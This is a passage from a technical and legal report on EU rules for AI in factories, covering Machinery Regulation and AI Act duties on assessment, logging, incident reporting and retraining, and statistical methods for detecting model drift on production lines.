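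Under the broad reading, frozen models count too, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek (2025) takes this view, although as a testing company it would benefit from wider assessment duties. Recital 54 is better support, because it justifies outside assessment by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen neural network also depends on data and is opaque. Recital 55 does not clearly exclude the detector, because it describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the detector's rules for recognising a person.

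The broad reading is probably right. Under the narrow one, outside assessment would be compulsory only for models that keep learning, and manufacturers have no way under TR 5469 to justify using those in a safety function. The frozen models that they can realistically sell would not need outside assessment. However, recitals only help to interpret a law, and a court could decide that "evolving" has its ordinary meaning.

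Retraining is an intermediate case. If a supplier installs a new version of the detector every three months, each version is frozen, but the product's behaviour changes over the years. The word "partially" might cover this. Whether or not it does, Recital 32 makes clear that the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates already planned when the machine is sold.

The dispute matters less for person detectors sold separately. Under the regulation, makers of devices that detect people must already use a notified body unless they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards for AI are available yet under the regulation. The dispute matters more for a detector built into a robot cell, because a manufacturer relying on the narrow reading might carry out the whole assessment itself.

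IBF Solutions reports that four industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the AI provisions by at least 24 months because their meaning was unsettled. The ETUC opposed the request in November 2025. It argued that machines with AI safety functions are rightly classed as high-risk, which makes assessment by a notified body crucial, and that a delay would create more uncertainty and more non-compliant machines. The associations dropped the request in an updated paper in March 2026, without giving a reason. The provisions will therefore apply from 20 January 2027.

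Manufacturers had hoped the Commission's guide to the regulation would settle the question. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) says that the experts drafting the chapter on AI safety functions disagreed so much that their leader wrote a "base" proposal for them to comment on. In October 2026 the editorial group had still not fully approved the AI draft, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's expert group on machinery approved the guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026, but none deals with AI safety functions.

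Even a finished chapter would not end the dispute, because the guide is "purely supportive and non-binding", according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The European Union does allow the Commission to make binding changes to the list of products that need outside assessment. One permitted reason for adding a high-risk category is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, which fits frozen models well. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a robot maker would be wise to plan for outside assessment.

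### What existing certificates cover

*Safer industry thanks to AI* (Invanta, 2025) describes the clearest example of a certified AI safety function, a camera sensor that reacts within milliseconds and stops the machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. Invanta announced that the sensor was certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind in the world to achieve this.

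SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. That may be enough where a machine could only bruise someone, or where the sensor supplements other protection. A large robot that could kill people typically needs PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, so this sensor's certificate alone would not justify using it in place of the fence.

A buyer also needs to know the conditions attached to a certificate. TÜV SÜD certified a conventional safety controller made by Pilz for uses up to PL e and SIL 3, but only if the user follows the specifications in the accompanying report. For an AI camera, the equivalent conditions should include distance, lighting, clothing, posture and the exact model version. A factory where people often kneel behind pallets should check that the assessor tested the camera with kneeling people.

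Other certificates for AI cover less than a buyer might assume. The camera maker LUIS advertises a deep-learning camera certified under GS-BAU-70, a German test principle for assistance systems on machines and commercial vehicles. A system that warns a driver still depends on the driver to brake. Germany's statutory accident insurers have since introduced a separate principle, GS-BAU-71, for cameras that distinguish people from objects, and DGUV (2026) has applied it since February 2026.

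TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate in August 2026, to a research centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The certificate covers the centre's management processes. A well-run development process makes serious mistakes less likely, but a factory can't use such a certificate to show that a particular camera will detect a worker.

Drift is also a problem for certification, because an assessor can only test the version that exists at the time. If new workwear makes the person detector less accurate, the supplier can retrain it, but may then need a new assessment before the factory can install the improved version.

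## What must be recorded and monitored once an AI system is in service?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must log its own operation, the factory must monitor it, and the provider must keep checking that it still meets the law's requirements. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires records of a machine's safety software and of some of its decisions, but does not require anyone to analyse them. Software that assigns tasks and scores workers will therefore face stricter monitoring rules than a camera that stops a robot. This difference will last until the Commission adds most of the AI Act's duties to machinery law, which it must do by August 2028.

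### Automatic logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information service, these logs must help people identify situations where the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

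The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a system that assigns tasks has to decide which events to log. A useful log would contain the model version, the data behind each roster and every change a supervisor makes. If a supervisor accepts 400 rosters in a row without changing one, the rosters may be very good, or the supervisor may not be checking them properly.

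Two standards in preparation would give providers more guidance. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went to DIN and the other national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026. Its examples of events include changes in sensor readings, data quality and the accuracy of the model's predictions. An expected change that does not happen also counts as an event. This is useful for a person detector, because a missed person produces no detection to log. If a laser scanner detects something at the entrance to the cell and the camera does not, the system can log the missing detection, but only because it has a second device to compare with the camera.

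ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, contains more of the technical detail. It covers events from ordinary operation (such as software errors), automated monitoring (such as signs of drift) and human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises what a log must contain after an error: the error code, its severity, what the system tried next and whether it notified anyone. According to the draft that DIN published in December 2025, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and logging can itself reduce the system's performance. The European draft therefore includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

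Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that neither standard was finished. DIN lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but the European version still as a final draft. Publication of prEN 18229-1 is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty starts for task assigners. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone will be a sensible engineering choice, but it gives no presumption of conformity unless the Official Journal cites the European version.

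### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. The supplier will usually hold the logs if the task assigner runs on its cloud server, and the factory will hold them if the software runs on the factory's own computers. Each must keep its logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

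Keeping logs for six months can be too short for harm that develops slowly. Suppose the task assigner gives a worker too much heavy lifting in January, and a doctor diagnoses a back injury in October. A factory that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the January rosters. The European draft links retention to the type of harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must cover the period until somebody can identify it and attribute it to a cause.

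A log of workers' scores and shifts is personal data, however, and data protection law forbids an employer to keep it longer than necessary. A provider can ease the conflict with record-keeping duties by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Someone investigating the October injury could then still find the right rosters, but a manager could not browse them out of curiosity.

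### Accuracy and feedback loops

A log is more useful if people know how well the system is supposed to perform. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figures, so the provider's statement becomes the benchmark for later monitoring. Suppose the instructions state that the task assigner predicts the length of a job to within four minutes on average. If the average error grows to nine minutes, the factory has specific grounds for complaint.

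Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from.

For example, Anna and Ben pack parcels equally fast, but the layout of station A allows 60 parcels an hour and that of station B only 50. The task-assignment system happens to put Anna at A and Ben at B. When it is next updated with the results, it rates Anna as 20% faster and assigns her to A again. Because Ben never works at A, each further week of data seems to confirm the mistake. The provider could prevent this by comparing workers only with others at the same station, or by rotating staff at random for some shifts.

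Retraining a model every three months would still create the same feedback loop, in quarterly steps. A provider might argue that such a model does not "continue to learn" because each version is frozen, but it would be wise to take the same precautions, since the requirement to perform consistently also applies to frozen models.

### What the factory must watch

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use, so the quality of a factory's monitoring depends heavily on what the provider has written. Under Article 13, the instructions must cover necessary maintenance and its frequency and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A factory given only the advice to "monitor performance regularly" should ask for more detail before signing the contract.

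The factory must suspend the task assigner if it may present a risk, which here means that it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A roster that gives somebody two dull shifts in a row falls well short of that threshold, but software that repeatedly assigns heavy lifting to people returning from back injuries probably meets it. In practice, the factory can suspend the software quickly only if supervisors can still write a roster by hand.

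### The provider's monitoring plan

One factory often has too little data to recognise a pattern. Suppose a factory normally sees one back strain every six months, and sees two in the six months after installing the task assigner. About one factory in four would see two or more by chance. But if 50 factories use the same software and together report 100 strains instead of the usual 50, chance is no longer a believable explanation. Only the provider can compare reports from all the factories.

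Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether the system still complies with the requirements for high-risk AI. The provider therefore cannot just wait for complaints. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, an AI system that assigns tasks might send workers to a machine because a separate maintenance model wrongly predicts that the machine is about to fail.

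The provider needs data from its customers for this, but Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". A factory may also be reluctant to share staff records or production figures. The supply contract should therefore specify which data the factory will send, how often and in what form. The daily exchange between the Yokkaichi plant and Yokogawa shows that a factory and a supplier can share data regularly if both want to.

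The monitoring must follow a written plan, which the provider has to prepare before sale because it is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. The European Union removed that power in the Omnibus to give providers more flexibility, and instead told the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the duties take effect for task assigners. With this flexibility, authorities will find it harder to compare plans that use different formats and measures.

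Article 72 doesn't specify how often to test a system, which statistical methods to use or how much accuracy it may lose before somebody has to act. The standard EN 18286 may help providers organise their monitoring. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, which must include post-market monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the AI Act. The standard is not specific to any sector, so a provider will still have to choose its own thresholds for factory software.

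Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone them. However, they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of factory AI therefore in practice have no duties under them yet.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

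| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two-day limit could matter to a factory whose power plant also heats the neighbouring town. For most factories, the relevant limits are 10 and 15 days. A provider that doesn't yet know the cause can send an incomplete report and complete it later. If the factory discovers the incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules itself.

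After reporting, the provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to retrain a faulty model immediately to protect people should first preserve the old version and keep the system switched off in the meantime.

Article 73 doesn't require a report when an AI system's failure almost injures somebody, because the definition of a serious incident requires actual harm or an actual breach of the law. The provider's monitoring plan should still cover such near misses. Under machinery law, member states must send the Commission data every five years on accidents and serious "close calls" involving certain categories of machinery, to help it decide which categories need stricter assessment. This reporting may improve future rules, but it is far too slow to warn other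 factories about a faulty detector.

### Records under the Machinery Regulation

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires manufacturers to build two kinds of record into control systems. The first is a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold or first used, which must remain available for five years after each upload. If a supplier installs a new version of the person detector in March 2028, the record must remain available until March 2033. A separate rule requires the machine to identify its installed safety software at all times, so the version can still be identified if the cell is running it in 2034.

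The other record contains data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, which the machine must keep for one year after collecting them. This requirement applies only to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy, so the dispute over frozen models affects it too. If a detector that stopped learning before delivery is not self-evolving, its manufacturer has to provide the five-year log but not the one-year record of decisions. Investigators would then know which version was running at the time of an accident, but perhaps not what the model had detected in the seconds before it.

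Both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and no one has to review them before then. A detector that processes 20 images a second makes about 1.7 million decisions a day, so a year's record could contain more than 600 million decisions without anyone calculating how many people the detector missed.

Even a complete record cannot by itself show how well the model performs, because it contains the model's conclusions and not what was in front of the camera. An entry reading "no person" looks the same whether the cell was empty or a worker was crouching behind a pallet. To measure performance, somebody has to compare the record with independent evidence, such as the scanner's readings, a reviewer's judgement or a test in which a person walks into the camera's view. Somebody also has to decide in advance which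 result would be bad enough to stop the robot.

The word "exclusively" is also a problem because, read strictly, it bars the manufacturer from using the stored decisions to check whether its detector is getting worse. A better reading is that the word limits the purpose of the compulsory record, so a manufacturer may collect similar data for monitoring if data protection law allows it. The Commission should settle this when it adapts Article 72 for machinery, since a provider can hardly analyse performance data that it may use only to show an authority.

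Other parts of machinery law come closer to requiring performance monitoring. Manufacturers must design machines so that users can test the safety functions, where applicable, and must supply any special equipment and test procedures needed. A robot maker could provide a test dummy and instructions for presenting it to the camera at the start of each shift. Where the risks justify it, manufacturers must also test samples of machines already on the market and investigate complaints. These tests and investigations could reveal a badly performing detector, but the duties don't require anyone to monitor its accuracy continuously.

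| Duty | Task assigner that scores workers, under the AI Act from December 2027 | Person detector on a robot, under the Machinery Regulation from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic records | Events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | Interventions and safety-software versions; safety-related decisions if the system is self-evolving |
| Minimum retention | Six months, or longer if the purpose requires it | Five years for interventions and versions, one year for decisions |
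| Purpose of the records | Identifying risks and monitoring the system | Proving conformity when an authority asks |
| Monitoring by the factory | Follow the instructions, and suspend use if the system may present a risk | No duty in the regulation; workplace law requires maintenance and inspection |
| Monitoring by the supplier | Continuous collection and analysis of performance data under a written plan | Sample tests and investigation of complaints where the risks justify them |
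| Incidents | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days | No AI-specific deadline; the manufacturer must immediately tell the authorities if a non-compliant machine presents a risk |

Employers must also report workplace accidents under national law, whether or not AI was involved. If a robot strikes a worker, the employer might report it to the labour inspectorate without anyone telling the company that trained the camera model.

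### When retraining requires a new assessment

If monitoring reveals drift, retraining the model may correct it but also changes a product that has already been assessed. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system must have a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

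Planned retraining can therefore avoid a new assessment. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that keep learning, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A plan for the task assigner might allow monthly retraining on the same types of data, and require each new version to predict a fixed set of past shifts at least as accurately as the old one before it is released. If the provider later adds workers' punctuality as an unplanned input, the system may no longer meet the requirements on data and bias, and probably needs a new assessment. A new feature that recommends whom to dismiss would change the intended purpose.

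A factory that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This could happen if the factory's engineers retrain the task assigner on their own data in a way the supplier never planned. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must generally give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Even so, many factories would be better off asking the supplier to do the retraining.

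A similar test probably determines when an older system loses its exemption from the Act under Article 111(2), because recital 177 treats the "significant change" that ends the exemption as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a task assigner first sold in November 2027 would not have undergone a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider could not cite a retraining plan approved in one. Recital 39 of the Omnibus adds to the uncertainty by stating both that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged" and that a "significant change" ends it. Routine retraining on the same types of data probably preserves the exemption, but new inputs or a new purpose could end it.

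The Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" more narrowly, in a way that suits hardware better than models. A physical or digital change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

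Suppose a factory retrains its person detector without the manufacturer's involvement, and the new version is worse at recognising crouching people. If the factory has to add a laser scanner and connect it to the safety controller, the change is a substantial modification, and the factory takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment. If it puts up a plain fence instead, the safety control system stays the same, and the change probably does not meet the definition. It is also doubtful whether the definition applies when the only remedy is a better model, even though the risk to workers has increased just as much.

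If a notified body has certified a detector's type, a manufacturer that retrains the detector must inform that body of changes that may affect conformity, and the body decides whether to examine the new version. Even an improved version may therefore have to wait for approval. Manufacturers can reduce that delay by agreeing with the notified body, before the first sale, on the kinds of retraining they expect and the tests each new version must pass. Neither law requires a new assessment just because an unchanged model has drifted, so a detector can keep its certificate after becoming less accurate.

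## How is a deployed model's performance measured on a production line?

A factory measures a deployed model by comparing its recent inputs, outputs and errors with those from a period when it was known to work. Inputs and outputs are easy to compare because a computer already records them. Measuring errors takes more work, because somebody has to establish the right answer independently of the model, and on a good production line most of those checks find nothing wrong. The AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems but prescribes no statistical method, so engineers mostly adapt the quality control methods that factories already apply to their machines.

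The procedure usually has six steps:

1. Record a baseline before the model goes live, and set acceptance limits.
2. Check whether new inputs still resemble the baseline.
3. Check whether the outputs, such as the share of rejected parts, have changed.
4. Take a sample of parts and establish the true answer, or label, for each.
5. Compare the model's answers with the labels and the limits.
6. If the model is outside the limits, fall back to another method, repair the equipment or retrain the model.

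### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the press shop makes 10,000 panels a day, of which 50 are cracked. The inspection model has a recall of 98%, meaning it flags 98% of the cracked panels, but it also flags 2% of the good ones. On an average day it flags 49 cracked panels and 199 good ones. Only about one in five flagged panels is cracked, because good panels are so common that 2% of them far outnumber the cracked ones.

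Accuracy, the share of all panels the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure here because a model that passed every panel would score 99.5%, higher than this model's 98%. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) criticises published research on circuit-board inspection for relying on accuracy. In the paper's case study, a model sorts through boards that an older inspection system has rejected, so that people have fewer to re-examine. The study measures the model's slip rate, the share of defective boards it wrongly releases, and its volume reduction, the share of good boards it spares inspectors from re-examining. According to the paper, realistic shop-floor targets are a slip rate of at most 1% and a volume reduction of at least 40%.

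A baseline can also overstate performance if engineers shuffle old and new data together before splitting them into training and test sets. In the circuit-board data, some groups of similar readings appeared only in certain periods. Random selection would train the model on examples from every period, which is impossible in production because later data doesn't exist yet. Pfab and Rothering therefore trained the model on the first half of the data and tested it on five consecutive slices of the second half, to see how it would have performed after installation.

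### Changed inputs and changed answers

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines two main forms of drift, with X as the inputs and Y as the correct answer. Feature drift, or data drift, is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each answer for a given input.

If new steel arrives with a thicker film of oil, the images change but a crack still counts as a defect, so this is feature drift. If the customer starts rejecting hairline scratches that it used to accept, the images stay the same but some of the correct answers change, which is concept drift. Changes to the process itself can also cause concept drift. In chemical production, a small modification can change how the properties of the raw materials affect the product, so the same readings lead to a different result.

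A factory can detect feature drift without labels by comparing old and new inputs, but it generally can't detect concept drift that way. If a customer tightens its rules, for example, the camera takes the same pictures and the model gives the same answers, so nothing in the recorded data looks unusual. The factory needs labels to find out that some of those answers are now wrong.

Changes in a model's inputs, or feature drift, are often harmless. The optimiser at Yokkaichi, for example, coped with large seasonal temperature swings. But a model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as a weld inspection system described below did, so IEEE's *Concept drift* overstates the case when it describes concept drift as the form of drift that harms predictions. An alarm about the inputs is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

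### Watching the inputs

Engineers can compare inputs with a significance test, which shows whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain, or with a distance, which shows how much they differ. One common distance is the population stability index (PSI). An engineer divides the range of an input into bins, then compares the share of recent readings in each bin (aᵢ) with the share at baseline (rᵢ):

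PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero if each bin's share of images is the same as at baseline. Suppose that at baseline 25% of panel images were dark, 50% medium and 25% bright, and that with the new steel the shares are 10%, 50% and 40%. The dark bin contributes (0.10 − 0.25) × ln(0.10 / 0.25) = 0.137, the medium bin 0 and the bright bin 0.071, for a PSI of about 0.21. This is above the customary alarm threshold of 0.2, so someone should look at the images.

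This threshold produces many false alarms when samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not drift. With ten bins, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 days at 150 records, and on fewer than two at 200. This happens because chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1) / (number of records), which for ten bins and 50 records is 9 / 50 = 0.18, just below the threshold.

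The press shop has thousands of images a day, so it can use PSI safely. A chemical plant that makes four batches a week would need almost a year to collect 200 readings, so it would do better with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This significance test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size Singh tried.

### Watching the outputs

For outputs, a factory can use a control chart, a graph with limits that a stable process rarely crosses. If the model normally flags a share p of the panels and inspects n panels a day, the limits for the daily share are

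p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the press shop, p is 0.0248 and n is 10,000, so the limits are 0.0248 ± 0.0047, or between 201 and 295 flagged panels a day. If oil streaks double the false-alarm rate to 4%, the model will flag about 447 panels, and the chart will show the problem on the first day. (The formula assumes that panels vary independently. Cracks often come in runs, so a plant may have to widen the limits to match its real day-to-day variation.)

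The chart is much worse at showing missed cracks. Suppose the new steel cracks in a finer pattern and recall falls to 80%.

| Per 10,000 panels, 50 of them cracked | Recall 98% | Recall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked panels flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Cracked panels passed | 1 | 10 |
| Good panels flagged | 199 | 199 |
| All flagged panels | 248 | 239 |
| Cracked share of passed panels | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 97.9% |

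Ten times as many cracked panels now leave the press shop, but the number of flagged panels falls only from 248 to 239, well within the limits. A model that missed every crack would still flag about 199 good panels a day, just below the lower limit, and random variation would bring the count within the limits on about two days in five. A sudden change in the flag rate is worth investigating, as *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) advises, but a steady rate is weak evidence that the model still works.

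### Sampling for true labels

If workers re-examine every flagged panel, the factory gets those labels without extra work. It would see confirmed cracks fall from 49 a day to 40, but it would see the same drop if the presses had started making fewer cracked panels. To tell whether the model is missing more cracks or the presses are making fewer, somebody has to check panels that the model passed.

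How many panels does that take? At 80% recall, about 0.1% of passed panels are cracked. To exclude that rate with 95% confidence, the factory needs n randomly chosen panels without a single crack, by the same reasoning as for the person detector's failure-free test hours:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

At ten seconds a panel, inspecting 3,000 panels takes more than eight hours. The calculation also assumes that inspectors find every crack. If they find only 80%, as the students who checked circuit boards without help did, they need a sample of about 3,750. A model that works well can also fail the test. At 98% recall, 3,000 passed panels contain 0.3 cracked ones on average, so inspectors will find at least one in about a quarter of samples. They would then have to examine about 4,700 panels in total and find no second crack to reach the same conclusion.

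Monitoring rare errors therefore requires large samples, and the samples must grow as production improves and defects become rarer. If only five panels in 10,000 were cracked, a fall in recall to 80% would leave about one cracked panel in 10,000 among those passed, and the sample would have to be ten times larger.

A smaller daily sample spreads out the inspection work but delays the discovery of a problem. If the press shop re-inspects 300 passed panels a day, it will take three days on average to find the first missed crack, and by then about 30 cracked panels will have gone on to the next station. One missed crack is also weak evidence that the model has degraded, since a model working normally misses one a day.

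Testing the model on known defects measures recall much faster, in a few minutes. If the factory keeps a set of cracked panels and runs 14 of them past the camera, a model with 80% recall will catch them all only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so a perfect score rules out 80% recall with 95% confidence. But the result applies only to cracks like those in the set. If cracks in the new steel form a finer pattern, the model may keep passing the test while missing them on the line. A sensible plan combines a frequent test on known defects with a slower random sample of passed parts, and adds every missed crack to the set.

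Having people check only the panels about which the model is least confident provides useful data for retraining, but it doesn't show how many cracks get through overall, because a model can be confident and wrong. Automatic methods for choosing what to label still require manual labelling. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) reports that leading drift detectors that work with partly labelled data need labels for 5% of it on average, and in some cases for all of it. For the press shop, 5% would mean 500 panels a day.

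Labels for some factory models take almost no extra work to collect. If a task assigner predicts how long a job will take, the actual time is known when the worker finishes. The optimiser's predictions about the liquid level can be checked within minutes. Labels for a person detector are much harder to collect, because its own records don't show whom it missed.

### Drift in real production data

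The most detailed recent study, *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026), covers about 1,200 batches of a chemical that Merck produced for chipmakers over five years. Its model predicts one quality measurement from the properties of the raw materials. During those years, the inputs changed abruptly when a supplier moved production to another site, and gradually because of wear, weather and ageing materials.

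Without retraining, the model's errors persistently exceeded the range between the upper and lower control limits, so its predictions were useless for deciding whether a batch would be acceptable. Retraining every 100 batches, or roughly every six months, helped only a little. Retraining every five batches, or about every ten days, reduced out-of-range predictions by about 80%. The benefit may be smaller than that, since in the study's broader benchmark the same schedule reduced the worst predictions by 25 to 30% after the sudden change and by 10 to 15% under gradual drift.

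Even the retrained model identified only 1.9% of the batches that turned out to be outside the control limits when it predicted a single value for each batch. Gao and colleagues then had it predict a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and flagged a batch if the range crossed a limit. This identified more than 80% of the out-of-limit batches. A wider range also flags more good batches, so a plant using this method should count those false alarms too.

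*VMLC* (Mascha, 2023) describes an image model that checks laser welds at Osram Automotive. About 4% of its 14,700 training and test images showed defects. In use, the model misclassified types of defect that were not in those images, such as two weld beads at once, and mechanical variation shifted the centre of the image. Mascha added a second network that compresses and reconstructs each image, with larger errors for unfamiliar images. A control chart tracks the average reconstruction error over the last 50 images, with a limit three standard deviations above the baseline.

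To test the chart, Mascha shifted and rotated images artificially. Without intervention, the model's accuracy, averaged over good and defective welds, fell from 97.1% to 63.5%, and it recognised only 54% of the defective welds. Four simulated camera repairs restored accuracy to 96.2% when timed by the chart, but to only 84.9% on a fixed schedule. A chart based on the model's own confidence did as well as the one based on reconstruction error, but required 14 repairs instead of four. Operators soon stop trusting a system that summons them for no visible reason.

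The weld chart needed no labels, which is a big advantage on a fast line. But the drift in the test was artificial and changed only the images. If the customer changed its definition of a good weld, the chart would not show the change.

Samsung's chip factories use models to predict the results of physical measurements from sensor readings, because staff measure only a sample of the wafers. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the sensor readings changed gradually and that the measured values rose over several months. Their method keeps the main model fixed and makes small corrections after each wafer. On the latest, held-back data from two datasets, it performed 6.1% and 10.1% better than the strongest alternative. However, the tests assumed that the true value of each wafer was available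 before the model predicted the next one. A factory that measures one wafer in 20 would be able to correct its model far less often.

*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes a system that monitored a model for the vacuum pumping stage of a remelting process at the Swedish steelmaker Uddeholm. The system compares the distribution of recent data with a reference and retrains the model when the difference exceeds a set threshold. Performance improved by 12%, but the system also filters out poor-quality data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from detecting drift.

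None of these results shows how long it typically takes to detect drift in a factory after it starts. Measuring this delay requires knowing when the drift began. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) explains that real data don't contain this information, so such research relies almost entirely on synthetic data. The date of Merck's supplier change is known, but a model retrained on a fixed schedule doesn't need to detect drift. A factory that records the date of every new supplier, new lamp and camera adjustment can later work out how long its own monitoring took to react to each.

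### Falling back, repairing or retraining

When a model crosses a limit, the factory first has to protect production, for example by having people inspect every panel or by returning the valves to a conventional controller, before it looks for the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats retraining, alerting people and returning to an earlier version as separate responses, and the choice depends on what has changed. If a lens is dirty, somebody should clean it, because retraining on blurred images would adapt the model to the dirt and might make it perform worse once the lens was clean. If the steel has changed permanently, retraining is the right response. Returning to an earlier version helps only if the latest update caused the problem.

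*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cycle in operation. Their employer, Liveline Technologies, has run models that adjust process settings in car-part factories since 2023. It manages more than 200 pairs, in which one model simulates the process and the other chooses the settings. Once a week, software checks performance and compares incoming sensor data with the training data, using PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A conventional controller runs in parallel and takes over if the AI is unavailable or proposes settings outside the permitted range.

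According to the company's internal figures, all from plants that process polymers, the models for each product are retrained an average of 3.2 times a quarter. Loss of performance triggers 32% of these retraining cycles, and the other 68% follow changes to equipment or the process, such as new tooling. This suggests that a maintenance calendar can be as useful as a drift detector. About 22% of retrained models fail a test on past production runs, so a factory that installed every retrained model automatically would sometimes make things worse. A new model must also outperform the old one before it goes into service.

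Using the Merck data, Gao and colleagues retrained a model every 100 batches on only the latest 100 batches. When drift was gradual, this sometimes produced more bad predictions than not retraining at all. Retraining too often can also do harm, because a model may forget older patterns that later return, such as the effects of summer heat.

Retraining also needs labels. *Trimming the Risk* (2024), which deals with visual inspection, warns that letting the model label its own training images is likely to introduce errors in difficult cases. In the press shop, a model that mistakes fine cracks for clean steel would label those images as good panels, and retraining on them would reinforce the mistake.

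### What the measurement standards leave open

The main international document on measuring the performance of a classification model, such as one that sorts panels into good and cracked, is the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), which sets out measurement methods. ISO confirmed it in 2025 but plans to replace it. The draft successor, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, was out for consultation among ISO's members in mid-2026. It also covers models that predict a number, such as a batch's viscosity, and models that group or recommend items.

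Common methods help a buyer compare suppliers. If two suppliers both advertise 98% recall, a buyer can compare the figures only if both calculated recall in the same way and on similar panels. But these documents give general guidance on how to measure, and the user still has to decide what level of performance is acceptable. There is also little guidance on monitoring after installation, which practitioners repeatedly asked for in the workshops behind the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

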